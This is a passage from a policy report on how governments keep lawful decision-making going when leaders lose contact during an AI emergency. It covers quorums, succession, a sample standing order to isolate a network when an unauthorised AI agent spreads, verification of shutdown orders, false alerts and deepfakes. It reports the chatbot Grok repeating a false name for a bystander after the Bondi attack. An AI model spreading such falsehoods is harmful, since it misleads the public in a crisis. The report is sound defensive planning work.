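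The operator should require as many codes as the quorum has members. If the operator accepted four, two sites could each send a valid-looking order that the full group had never approved. If the operator required eight, a properly made decision could be held up for lack of codes.

One version divides a single secret among the holders. If any two holders should be able to recover it, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. For the line *y* = 42 + 7*x*, the secret is 42, and three holders receive the points (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Any two points determine the line and reveal 42, but one point does not, because lines of every possible starting height pass through it. Requiring six holders takes a curve that needs six points to determine it. Real systems calculate with remainders so that five holders together learn nothing about the secret.

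Whoever assembles the secret from the members' pieces then knows all of it and could attach it to another order. The secret should therefore work only once, or the members should never assemble it. They can instead sign the same text separately, so that each signature covers the order's wording, site and number. Separate signatures take more characters to send, but they show the recipient who approved the order.

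If each of nine holders has a 3% chance of losing control of their code, a thief has about a 24% chance of obtaining at least one code and well under a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining six. The second figure applies only if the losses are independent, so it does not cover a theft from the office that printed all nine.

### Numbering and merging decisions

Two sites that decide separately will need to combine their records. Each should write down the exact text of every decision, the time, who took part, how staff checked their identities, how each person voted and what information they had.

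Decision numbers show which decisions came first only if each site has its own series. The capital can use C1, C2 and C3, and the backup site B1, B2 and B3. Each entry should also give the latest number its makers had seen from the other site. If B4 is marked "last seen: C2", its makers did not know about C3, so any contradiction between the two is probably an accident. Clock times are a weaker guide, since clocks drift and the later order may rest on older information. Lamport and colleagues also recommend sequence numbers, to protect against replay attacks.

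When contact returns, the sites should exchange records before either issues anything new. Most entries will not conflict, and the full group can confirm them together. Where orders conflict, the plan can specify which one stands until the group decides, perhaps the one that is easier to undo. If C3 told an operator to disconnect a line and B4 told it to keep the line running, the group makes one new decision that cancels both orders by number. If the new order said only "disregard the earlier instruction," the operator would not know which one the group meant.

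When an action cannot be undone, the record should keep the original decision, even if the group now thinks it was mistaken, so that investigators can see what each site knew.

### What the law counts as a meeting

Law may define a quorum differently from the arithmetic above. Germany's rules are based on the number of people present, so a majority of those attending can decide. *Verfahren bei Entscheidungen der Bundesregierung und des Bundessicherheitsrats* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022), a briefing by the parliament's research service, describes three conditions that the Federal Constitutional Court set for regulations made by the government. Every member must have notice of the decision and an opportunity to take part, enough members must participate, and a majority of those participating must agree. A site that could not tell the other what it was about to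 decide would struggle to meet the first condition. An attacker might therefore raise doubts about a decision by preventing one minister from receiving notice.

The German cabinet has a quorum when half the ministers are present, including the chair, who also breaks ties. Stopping a split group from deciding twice requires a quorum of more than half. The Bundesregierung's *Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2026) lists the Chancellor and nine others as members of the National Security Council but sets no quorum. If the cabinet's rule applies, as the research service said it did to the council's predecessor, five of the ten would be enough. Two groups of five could then both claim a quorum if the Chancellor chaired one and the deputy chaired the other. The deputy takes the chair when the Chancellor is unavailable, but the rules do not specify whether a broken connection makes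 the Chancellor unavailable.

German ministers can also decide in writing. The head of the Chancellery asks for replies by a deadline, and one objection stops the procedure. Silence does not count as consent, so a minister who is cut off is not counted as agreeing. The cabinet has used this method to confirm a decision it had taken without a quorum, and a split group could do the same once contact returned.

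The rules on remote attendance are less settled. In April 2022 the cabinet's rules did not cover decisions by telephone or video, and neither do the National Security Council's rules, which took effect in August 2025. The Bundesrat (2022), Germany's chamber of state governments, allows its committees to meet by video as an exception for a limited period and requires an attendance check at the start. On a failing network, the chair should repeat that check before a vote, since members may have dropped out unnoticed.

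The Austrian state of Tyrol has a clearer rule. The *Geschäftsordnung der Tiroler Landesregierung*, the state government's rules of procedure as copied on the legal database JUSLINE, lets the governor call a video meeting in exceptional circumstances, and members on the link count as present. The rule specifies sound and pictures, so a meeting held by ordinary telephone might not satisfy it. In Styria, another Austrian state, the quorum is half the members, including the governor or a deputy, according to JUSLINE.

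The validity of a remote vote can stay in dispute long after the vote is taken, as an American case shows. In May 2020 the House of Representatives authorised remote voting, and it later counted absent members towards the quorum that passed a $1.7 trillion spending package. Texas sued, arguing that the Constitution required a majority to be physically present. Graves (2025), writing for two of three appeal judges, rejected that argument. The third, Cory Wilson, disagreed, saying that Congress was "not free to define the Constitution's quorum requirement out of existence", according to The Washington Times (2026).

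Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026) reports that the full appeal court set the ruling aside in January 2026 and agreed to rehear the case. The judges later questioned both sides but did not say when they would rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House’s pandemic-era proxy voting policy*.

The case concerns a legislature, and the courts may treat an executive committee differently. But an emergency body can avoid much of this uncertainty by settling in law beforehand whether voice calls count, who checks attendance and how soon absent members must review the decision. If the law doesn't cover these points, a group could meet remotely, act on powers that individual ministers already hold, and confirm the joint decision in person when it can.

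### Ministers are not computers

In the computer science, each member counts as one interchangeable vote, but real committees rarely work that way. Germany's finance minister has a veto on questions of financial importance, so a majority without that minister may not be enough. The German cabinet has usually decided by consensus, and the coalition parties governing in 2022 had agreed not to outvote one another. A quorum of any five members would mean little politically if all five came from one party.

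Proxy votes can also cause double counting. When a German minister cannot attend, another minister whom the cabinet has named in advance can cast that minister's vote. If two sites each believed they held the same absent minister's vote, both would count it, even if everyone acted honestly.

A few false members can cause a bad cabinet decision when the honest ones are almost evenly divided. Lamport and colleagues argue that false members can change a majority vote only in such cases, and that neither outcome could then be called bad. Yet if seven honest ministers favoured evacuating a city by four to three, two impostors could turn that into a five-to-four vote against. Requiring six votes for any decision would prevent a formal decision against evacuation, but the city would still not be evacuated.

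Ministers also change their minds when they hear one another's reasons, whereas the computer methods combine views members have already formed. A secretariat that collects nine yes-or-no votes by satellite phone may never learn that one member knows something that would change the others' minds. It can send each member the main reasons for and against, then hold a second round in which anyone may change their vote. Two rounds of four-minute calls would take 72 minutes, so a short conference call is better if the group can manage one.

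Some bodies advise a single decision-maker, so they do not need a vote or a quorum. ExComm advised Kennedy, who could have decided alone, so a split among its members could not have produced two valid decisions. This arrangement works only if officials can reach the decision-maker and nobody else believes they have already taken over that role.

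## Who may decide when leaders are missing or out of contact?

If a leader dies, the law usually names the next person in line. A leader who is alive but out of contact is harder to plan for, because the post isn't vacant and colleagues can't tell how long this will last. Continuity plans are meant to settle in advance who may act, what they may do and when they must hand the power back.

### Succession, delegation and devolution

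The United States has published the fullest account of these arrangements. FEMA defines an order of succession as a formal, ordered list of positions whose holders may take over a post. It lists positions rather than names, so it stays correct when people change jobs. FEMA recommends listing at least three positions and suggests that the holder of one should normally work far from the others.

A delegation of authority is narrower. It lets someone carry out specified duties on a leader's behalf, and it sets out in writing the limits, the circumstances in which it takes effect and when it ends. A health minister's deputy might have power to release medical stocks but not to close the borders. It suits situations where a leader is out of contact for a few hours, because the deputy can do what is urgent without taking over the whole job.

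Devolution moves both authority and work to staff at another site. Leaders can decide to hand over (an active trigger), or the other site can take over without instruction when no leader is available (a passive trigger). A government needs a passive trigger if an attack silences its leaders without warning, but a broken network can set it off by mistake.

### Alternate sites, readiness and essential functions

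FEMA sorts alternate sites by how soon staff could use them. A hot site has working computers and telecommunications. A warm site has some equipment but needs more staff, supplies or software. A cold site is normally unstaffed, and technicians must activate its equipment before anyone can work there.

A hot site, which constantly copies the main site, is the clear choice after a fire, but a cold site could be better after an AI incident. The hot site would also copy corrupted files, while a cold site with equipment still in its boxes is slower to open but more likely to be clean. Moving staff to any site also takes time, and FEMA warns that relocation is poorly suited to emergencies that come without notice. Devolution avoids the move by transferring authority to staff already at a partner site, which FEMA's definition requires to use different equipment and systems.

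The US executive branch has four continuity readiness levels (COGCON), ranging from normal operations to full deployment of continuity staff to their alternate sites. The president sets the level. The 2007 presidential directive behind the system focuses on threats to the Washington area, but a faulty software update can also affect distant sites. In an AI emergency, a higher level might therefore mean both sending staff to an alternate site and disconnecting that site from shared systems.

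The same directive lists eight national essential functions, beginning with the continued functioning of constitutional government. FEMA makes identifying such functions the first step for any organisation building a continuity capability. A deputy can use the list to see what can wait. An acting minister with only two staff and a radio, for example, could postpone planning appeals.

### Britain's War Books

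American continuity guidance concentrates on who inherits authority and where they work, whereas Britain's War Books set out which department would do what, and in what order, as the country moved from peace to war. The actions included requisitioning ships and dispersing the government. *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* (Allison, 2026) traces the books to a single volume written before the First World War.

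The planners of the 1939 edition wrongly assumed that officials who had never seen the book could operate it when the time came. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who helped prepare it, wrote that this theory "proved to be fallacious" (quoted in Mason, 2026, *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*). Ministers also struggled to manage the measures without knowing well how each depended on the others. A deputy who first opens the plan during an AI emergency would have the same trouble.

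Accounts differ on when the practice ended. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) dates the last update to 2004, Mason says the government abandoned the book that year, and Allison says the practice fell away after 1991. All three could be right if officials neglected the book after 1991, then updated it one last time in 2004 before abandoning it.

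In July 2026 ministers told Parliament that they were updating the War Book as part of faster planning for home defence, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026). In September a defence minister said the government had committed to finishing the rewrite by the end of the year. The new books are classified, so the public cannot tell whether they cover an AI incident or losing contact with ministers.

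Mason argues that mayors and regional authorities should be able to carry on a "mosaic" defence if central government fails. The government has consulted on giving mayors a formal role in emergencies, but helping central government respond is a much smaller power than acting in its place.

### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. A fourth, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 a.m. President George W. Bush was in Florida when the attacks began and then boarded Air Force One. He remained alive and in office, so no rule of succession applied.

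On September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush could not reliably reach the people he needed. His line to Vice President Dick Cheney in the White House shelter kept cutting out, according to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. Military orders normally run from the president through the defense secretary to the commanders, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld became unreachable after the attack on the Pentagon, Garrett Graff writes in an article for History.com.

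On September 11, 2001, the FAA, the White House and the Defense Department each set up a conference call. According to the 9/11 Commission, until at least 10 a.m. none of the calls included the right officials from both the FAA, which was tracking the airliners, and the Defense Department, which had the fighter jets. The head of the FAA had not been told of a confirmed hijacking when she learned from television that a plane had hit the World Trade Center. The calls connected but lacked the right people, so a spare telephone line would not have helped.

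Some minutes after 10:10, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington and asked for authority to shoot it down. Cheney gave it. He gave it again when the aide reported the aircraft at 60 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed. The 9/11 Commission thought that the FAA might have been following a display of the aircraft's projected path, which would have shown it still approaching Washington after the crash.

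Cheney told the Commission that Bush had given him permission in a telephone call shortly before he gave the order, and Bush also remembered such a call. It does not appear in the logs or in the notes of people sitting near Cheney. According to American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*, Joshua Bolten, a White House aide in the room, had heard no earlier discussion with the President and suggested that Cheney ring Bush to confirm the order. The log shows a two-minute call at 10:18, in which Bush confirmed it. The Commission called the records incomplete, so the first call may still have happened, but nobody can show who had authorised the order when Cheney gave it.

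The order then took about 15 minutes to pass through the regional military commander, according to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*. Staff at the air defence centre in New York State received it but did not relay it to the fighters over New York and Washington, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots' only orders were to identify aircraft. Cheney meanwhile believed that American fighters had shot down two planes, NNBW's *Sept. 11 panel* reports.

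Other pilots, from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, did have permission to fire. The Secret Service had asked for the fighters and passed the permission to them outside the military chain of command. In an oral history excerpted by Bunk, one of the base's officers says their chain of command did not run through NORAD and they had no rules of engagement. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew these fighters were flying.

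A written delegation could have named who might authorise a shoot-down when the president was out of contact, but it would not have got the order to the pilots. To make sure the order arrived, the senders needed the pilots to read it back. A reply up the chain would also have corrected Cheney's belief about the two planes.

Shortly after 10:30 that morning, Cheney told Bush that an anonymous caller had threatened Air Force One and that officials considered the threat credible. The report was more alarming because it used the aircraft's code word, "Angel", but it proved unfounded. According to the Commission's *Notes*, the decision not to return to Washington came before the report, so the report did not cause it.

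### Three ways to prepare for silence

A government can prepare for its leaders being missing or out of contact by naming a deputy, approving a standing order or leaving sealed instructions. A standing order is an instruction approved in advance that takes effect if stated conditions are met.

Britain's letters of last resort are the best-known sealed instructions. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander has to establish that the government has been destroyed before opening the letter. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

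| | Named deputy | Standing order | Sealed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The deputy, on the night | Leaders, beforehand, for one situation | One leader, perhaps years earlier |
| What a communications fault can do | Leave two people giving orders, each unaware of the other | Set off the action while leaders are safe | Make a working government look destroyed |
| What a forged message can do | Announce a handover that never happened | Supply false evidence that the conditions are met | Imitate signs of life, so that nobody opens the letter |
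| Weakness when the silence is real | The deputy may be missing too | The situation may not match the conditions | The writer knew nothing of the actual crisis |

Communication faults are far more common than events that kill or trap a whole leadership, so a rule that lets a deputy take over after a period of silence will mostly take effect when the leaders are safe. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the leaders and a 1 in 20 chance of a fault that cuts all contact with them for six hours. A deputy who takes over after six hours of silence will then be right that the leaders are lost only about 2% of the time. If faults that last a whole day are ten times rarer, waiting a day raises the figure to about 17%, but leaves the country without a decision for that day. The deputy should therefore send someone to look for the leaders, and should start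 with powers that do little harm if the leaders turn up an hour later.

Authority that expires at a set time reduces the danger of two people giving orders at once. Suppose a chair holds a set of emergency powers until noon and can renew them for six hours at a time. At 11:30 the chair sends a renewal to the deputy, who acknowledges it. The chair may use the powers after noon only if that acknowledgement arrives. The deputy takes over at 12:15 only if no renewal has arrived.

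If the renewal is lost, the chair receives no acknowledgement and stops at noon, and the deputy starts at 12:15. If the acknowledgement is lost, the chair still stops at noon, but the deputy has seen a renewal and does not start. Nobody then holds the powers until the line recovers or the deputy takes over at 18:15. The chair and deputy never hold the powers at the same time, provided their clocks agree to within 15 minutes. Shorter periods would shorten the gap but require more messages. An attacker who blocks the line can force a handover, so the deputy must be as trustworthy as the chair.

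The method suits only powers that a country can do without for a few hours. For powers that someone must always hold, such as air defence, planners may prefer to let two people act.

### A sample standing order

Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposes that governments prepare emergency powers that start automatically under pre-defined conditions in an AI crisis. These would include powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions. Courts would set limits on the powers, and the government would be open about using them. Powers that start automatically can be used quickly, but an attacker who learns the conditions can try to create them. The invented order below therefore requires two people to confirm the facts. It concerns Harbour, an imaginary network that holds a transport ministry's port records and connects to other ministries.

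| Term | Text of the order |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two monitoring systems from different suppliers show an unauthorised AI agent altering Harbour's files or moving from Harbour to another network. The duty officer has also tried every channel in the printed plan for 30 minutes without reaching anyone who has authority over all the connected networks. |
| Who confirms | The ministry's security duty officer and a duty officer at the national cyber security agency. They work in different buildings, examine separate evidence, check each other's identity with printed cards and sign a paper form. |
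| Action | Disconnect Harbour from the internet and from other ministries. Leave its computers running, so that investigators can study them. |
| Limits | Harbour only. The order gives no power over other networks, private companies, telephones, broadcasting or any person's liberty. The ports' safety radio stays on. |
| Expiry | 12 hours after disconnection. The same two officers may renew it once, for 12 hours, with the written agreement of a minister or a named deputy. |
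| Cancellation | Any member of the emergency decision body may cancel it, once the officers have confirmed the member's identity. |
| Notice | Within two hours, by courier if necessary, to the decision body's secretariat, the clerk of the legislature and a named judge. |
| Review | An auditor who took no part reports within 14 days on the evidence, the harm and whether the trigger was right. The government publishes the report within 60 days, without details that would help an attacker. |

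Loss of contact alone never triggers the order, so a cut cable cannot by itself cause Harbour to be disconnected. An attacker trying to cause a needless disconnection would have to block the decision body's channels and also deceive two monitoring systems and two officers. The 30 minutes of calling is a drawback if the agent moves quickly. A stricter version could let the ministry's officer cut the internet connection at once, for two hours only, while the rest of the procedure continues.

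The officers' authority to cut the links between ministries expires after 12 hours, but reconnecting a network that is still compromised would be foolish. The transport ministry can still keep its own computers off the internet under its ordinary powers, and other ministries can refuse the connection under theirs.

Departments can already do a good deal under their ordinary powers. LBC's *Streeting warns of 'increasingly sophisticated cyber attacks'* reports that British departments took 32 government services offline after criminals tried to exploit a flaw that AI agents had found. A standing order is worth having where a network crosses departmental boundaries and officials might otherwise wait for a minister nobody can reach.

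A forged cancellation is as dangerous as a forged trigger, because an intruder would want the links restored. If the officers cannot confirm who sent the cancellation, Harbour stays disconnected until the order expires. This may infuriate a genuine member who has lost their card, but the delay cannot exceed 24 hours.

### When the silence is an excuse

Someone could claim to have lost contact with a leader in order to take power. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials cut the telephone lines to the Crimean villa where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. They then announced that he was too ill to govern and that the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, had assumed his duties. Their coup collapsed within three days, after Boris Yeltsin led resistance in Moscow and some troops refused to act.

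An AI emergency would give plotters better cover. Real outages would make it believable that the leader was out of contact, and if the leader managed to send out a video, the plotters could say it was AI-generated. Recipients could reject that claim if the leader also passed one of the identity checks described earlier.

The person who would gain power should therefore not be the one who certifies that the leader cannot be reached. Two officials outside the line of succession could log every attempt to reach the leader and send someone to the leader's last known location. Such a log would also have helped in 2001, when the records could not show who had approved what, even though everyone was acting honestly.

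A false claim can achieve less when emergency powers are narrow. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, but they cannot use it to amend the Act or the Human Rights Act, introduce conscription, ban strikes or create offences punishable by more than three months in prison. Mason considers these limits essential in peacetime but inadequate for a major war. The Cabinet Office describes the Act as broadly fit for purpose, though ministers have asked for views on where it needs updating. For emergency delegation, the ban on amending the Act matters most, because a deputy who could change the rules could extend their own term indefinitely.

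If emergency powers expire quickly, an acting leader must seek approval to keep them. Regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 need Parliament's approval within seven days, and courts can review them. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mason cites the legal scholar Clive Walker, who explains that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to submit to the Act's checks. If Walker is right, strict safeguards can push a government towards other laws with weaker ones, so emergency powers for lost contact should be easier to start than Britain's but just as hard to prolong.

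The legislature and the courts may be cut off too. Without a network, a courier can still take a printed notice to a clerk and a judge, which also makes it harder to deny later that the takeover happened. If the legislature cannot meet before the powers expire, its silence should not count as consent. A small cross-party committee, named beforehand, could grant one short extension. After that the powers lapse. This could be harmful in a real catastrophe, so the list of actions that hospitals, police and grid operators may take on their own authority has to be sufficient without those powers.

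There is some evidence that limits of this kind matter. Mason cites a study of 115 conflicts over 75 years, in which Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro found that wars typically reduced a standard index of democracy by 13%, and that the decline lasted up to a decade. They concluded that the outcome depended on political constraints. But wars differ from AI incidents in length and scale, and comparing countries cannot easily separate the effect of a constraint from the effect of whatever made a country adopt it.

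Rules for returning authority need to be as exact as rules for transferring it. FEMA advises planners to specify both how control passes to a devolution partner and how it returns. The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution sets such rules for the presidency. If the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve, the vice president immediately becomes acting president. The president can reclaim the office by declaring in writing that he or she is able to serve. If the vice president and a majority of the cabinet object within four days, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the president returns unless two-thirds of both houses vote that he or she is still unable to serve.

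That default favours the elected leader, so anyone who falsely claimed that a president was incapable would have to win over most of Congress to keep power. This protection works only if Congress can meet and the president can deliver a declaration that others accept as genuine.

On the day the leader returns, the acting leader should hand over a numbered list of every order still in force. The returning leader confirms or cancels each one by number, and from then on recipients refuse any new order in the acting leader's name.

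## How can people outside the room know that an order or warning is real?

An emergency decision body sends orders and warnings to operators and the public, who can check them in different ways. Operators are the organisations that must act on an order, such as AI developers, cloud and telecoms companies, grid controllers and hospital managers. There are few enough of them for the body to give each one codes and telephone numbers in advance. It cannot do this for the public, because a forger could easily learn a code that millions of people know. Ordinary people have to judge a warning by where it appears, who repeats it and whether it fits what they can see.

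### An order to switch off an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An unnamed source told Axios that officials first contacted the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a national security threat but no details, as relayed in Demir's *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (2026). A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., again without specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter, so it is unclear how long the company had.

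The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but not the order's authenticity.

Yet the 1 p.m. demand, as the source describes it, resembled the frauds discussed earlier. It was urgent, it came with a threat, and it left out facts that the company could have checked. The letter was easier to verify because it was an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item is subject to export controls, and lawyers could confirm which office had the legal power to issue one.

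Even a perfect code would not have shown whether the order was reasonable. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" three months earlier, after a contract dispute. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls almost 20 days after imposing them, in return for safety commitments, but did not say what would lead it to reimpose them. In August five senators asked the administration what standards it used, which agencies decided and how a company could challenge a restriction. An operator that knew the answers beforehand could more confidently comply first and dispute the order later.

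Anthropic's business customers had no notice, according to Spencer Fane. A hospital that relied on one of the models would have seen it stop working and could not have told whether the cause was a government order, a technical fault or an attack.

### Contacts, codes and questions

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that AI developers and a government agency each name people to handle incidents. They would keep emergency telephone lines open around the clock, as the US nuclear regulator and aviation accident investigators do. Developers would report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency would coordinate any containment. In Ortega's hypothetical example, a developer calls the line six hours after finding that someone has used its model to prepare an attack on the electricity grid.

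The proposal concerns reports to the government, but the same contacts could also be used for orders from the government. A company that already uses the line has a number it can call to check that an order is real, and the agency knows who will answer at night. The nuclear and aviation precedents show that such lines are practical. They are weaker evidence that the lines would work for orders to AI companies, which have much less experience of dealing with a regulator at night.

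That experience takes time to build. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler argue that most of the organisations needed in an AI crisis do not know Australia's emergency arrangements, and should not encounter them for the first time during a crisis. Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, looks for a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and a live drill in the past year. A government could test such a roster by calling the person on duty on a Sunday night.

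An order that an operator can check has five parts:

- The sender and recipient are on a printed list that both sides hold, with a deputy for each.
- A code or tag shows that the sender holds a secret issued in advance and that nobody has altered the text.
- The recipient rings back on the listed number, which catches a thief who has the codes but not the secretariat's telephone.
- The order cites the law that allows it and the office that holds the power, and the operator's lawyers have read that law beforehand.
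- The recipient can ask a question, and knows whether to act or wait if nobody answers.

Asking the question may also improve the order, since a developer might offer a narrower remedy. Anthropic's source said the company had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, and the eventual settlement included a new filter that blocked the technique at issue in over 99% of cases. Nobody can know whether an answer that afternoon would have led to the same filter without a shutdown, and building one takes time. But the government would have lost little by asking what the company could do within a day.

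A duty engineer who is convinced an order is genuine may still lack the authority to carry it out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for clearly defined authority to take disruptive actions such as isolating equipment or disabling an application. The company has to settle this internally, or the engineer will have to reach an executive for approval, possibly in the middle of the night. The agenda also calls for agreed roles across developers, platform providers and the businesses that use their models. If a developer withdraws a model from its own website while a cloud company continues to offer it, the order has only partly worked, so each order should list its other recipients.

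Emergency powers written for AI would also make an order's legal basis easier to check. A US bill called FRONTIER includes incident reporting and an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company's lawyers could read such a law in advance and list which office may order what, instead of having to work out how export controls apply to a chatbot after an order arrives.

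### When the shutdown order is the attack

A forged shutdown order can damage a power station or data centre without a break-in, because the staff will carry it out themselves. In the Anthropic case, one genuine letter led the company to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A forged order could do comparable harm to a cloud service on which hospitals, banks and the emergency body itself depend.

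Operators therefore have to decide when a call-back is worth the delay. They can weight each harm by its probability, as the body does with a doubtful warning. If one order in 20 is forged, the operator should call back whenever a needless shutdown would do more than 19 times as much harm as the delay. Needlessly cutting power to a city would easily do that much more harm than a five-minute delay.

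A valid tag reduces the need for a call-back. With the pocket-calculator method described earlier, only about one accepted order in 190,000 would be a lucky forgery. But an attacker may have stolen the sheet of secret numbers, which is far more likely than a lucky guess. If the chance of theft is one in 1,000, a call-back is still worthwhile when a needless shutdown would do about 1,000 times as much harm as the delay, or more. The tag is enough for an order to restart a backup server, because a false order would do little harm.

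The operator can prepare to carry out the order while checking that it is real. A hospital told to disconnect from the grid can start its generators while a manager rings the secretariat, and a data centre can save its customers' work. If the call shows that the order is forged, the operator should report it at once, since other operators may have received the same order and be about to obey it. The law can help by protecting staff who make a listed check before acting, because an engineer who fears prosecution for a five-minute delay may skip the call.

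### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received this alert on their phones, radios and televisions: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's Emergency Management Agency had sent it through the real alert system, but there was no missile. Checking the sender's identity could not have exposed the mistake, because the agency really had sent the alert.

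The agency had been running a drill at a change of shift. The drill opened with a recorded message that included the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The employee responsible for alerts later wrote that he had believed the attack was real, according to McGinnis (2018). Her Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, was for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and telephone companies. The outgoing supervisor had mentioned the drill to the incoming one only minutes beforehand. Each shift's part in the drill was unclear, and the day supervisor was not in the room.

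The state had first said that a team member issued an actual alert instead of a test, an explanation that the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018) repeated four days after the alert. A clearer screen would stop someone who picks the wrong option, but someone who believes a missile is coming will confirm every prompt. McGinnis testified that a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert because only one employee had misunderstood. Two officers who had heard the same confusing recording might both have been wrong, so the second should also call the military command that tracks missiles.

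Officials realised the error within minutes, when the alert reached their own phones. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency first published an authoritative denial at 8:20, on social media. It sent a correction through the alert system 25 minutes later, 38 minutes after the false alert. The agency's checklist for the drill had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert.

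The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. In her testimony, McGinnis set out the recommendations she expected:

- More than one qualified person should approve any alert that affects a large part of the population.
- Software should separate tests from live alerts.
- Agencies should send a correction over the same systems that carried the mistake, as well as by other means.

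Hawaii's agency had already adopted a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts, and the governor had suspended drills, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

The telephone companies passed the alert on within seconds and had no discretion to question it. Some broadcasters did not relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward alerts automatically, and McGinnis treated this as a fault to correct. Automatic forwarding is sensible for a missile that may be minutes away, but it means nobody after the sender can catch an error. A company that receives a shutdown order can call back to confirm it before acting, but a public warning needs to be checked before it is sent, with a correction drafted in advance.

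### A faked surrender

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers posted it on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, and it spread on social media. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a faked surrender. Zelensky rejected the message the same day in a video of his own.

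The warning prepared people for one particular lie, and the person the forger had imitated issued the denial. But the fake was also crude, with a head that did not sit naturally on the body, so the case does not show how much the warning and the denial helped, or whether they would work against a convincing fake.

A personal denial also depends on the leader being free and able to reach the public, and viewers who know that AI can imitate a president may doubt the denial too. A leader can make it more credible by appearing live at a known place before reporters from several organisations, who can ask questions and report what they saw. A government can also announce in advance how it would communicate its gravest decisions. For example, it could promise never to announce a surrender or an evacuation by video alone, a rule similar to the DWP's on texts and emails.

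### Real events dismissed as fake

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and injuring 38. *From Confusion to Extremism* (Lala, 2026) reports that deepfakes circulated rapidly afterwards. *Fake Minns, altered images and psyop theories* (Taylor) reports that posts on X claimed the injured were "crisis actors", meaning performers in a staged event.

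Grok, the chatbot built into X, then made the record harder to correct by wrongly naming the bystander who had tackled one of the gunmen as Edward Crabtree. AI had apparently generated the original false story too, according to the Australian news site Startup Daily. Users copied Grok's answer to contradict true posts about the real man, whose surname is al-Ahmed. Anyone who asked Grok to settle the matter got the same false name, which seemed to confirm the story.

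AI-driven falsehoods have played a role in other crises besides Bondi. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted at least 15 such major crises since July 2024. CETaS also interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated incident. It found that misleading AI content had in some cases complicated police work and encouraged violence. The count shows that such material now appears in many kinds of crisis, but it doesn't show how many people believed it or how often a crisis passes without it.

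Sam Stockwell of CETaS warns that attackers can exploit gaps in reliable information during a crisis (Stockwell (2026), in *Riot Starter*). This happened in Britain after the Southport murders in July 2024. Official information came late, false stories about the killer's identity spread in the meantime, and riots followed. The stories did harm without sophisticated technology.

Doubt can also weaken a true warning. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger imagines someone who receives a text message about a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city, assumes at first that it is fake, and has no real way to find out. People in Hawaii believed a false alert, but people who have seen many fakes may ignore a real warning. An emergency body could cause some of that disbelief by constantly warning about deepfakes without explaining how to recognise its genuine announcements.

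### Four invented crises

In September 2025 CETaS and the British think tank Demos brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to study how bad information could start or worsen a crisis. They developed four scenarios:

- a financial crash fed by disinformation
- a far-right chemical attack that deepfakes blame on a minority community
- a legal system undermined by corrupted digital records and evidence nobody can verify
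- a foreign technology power that uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services

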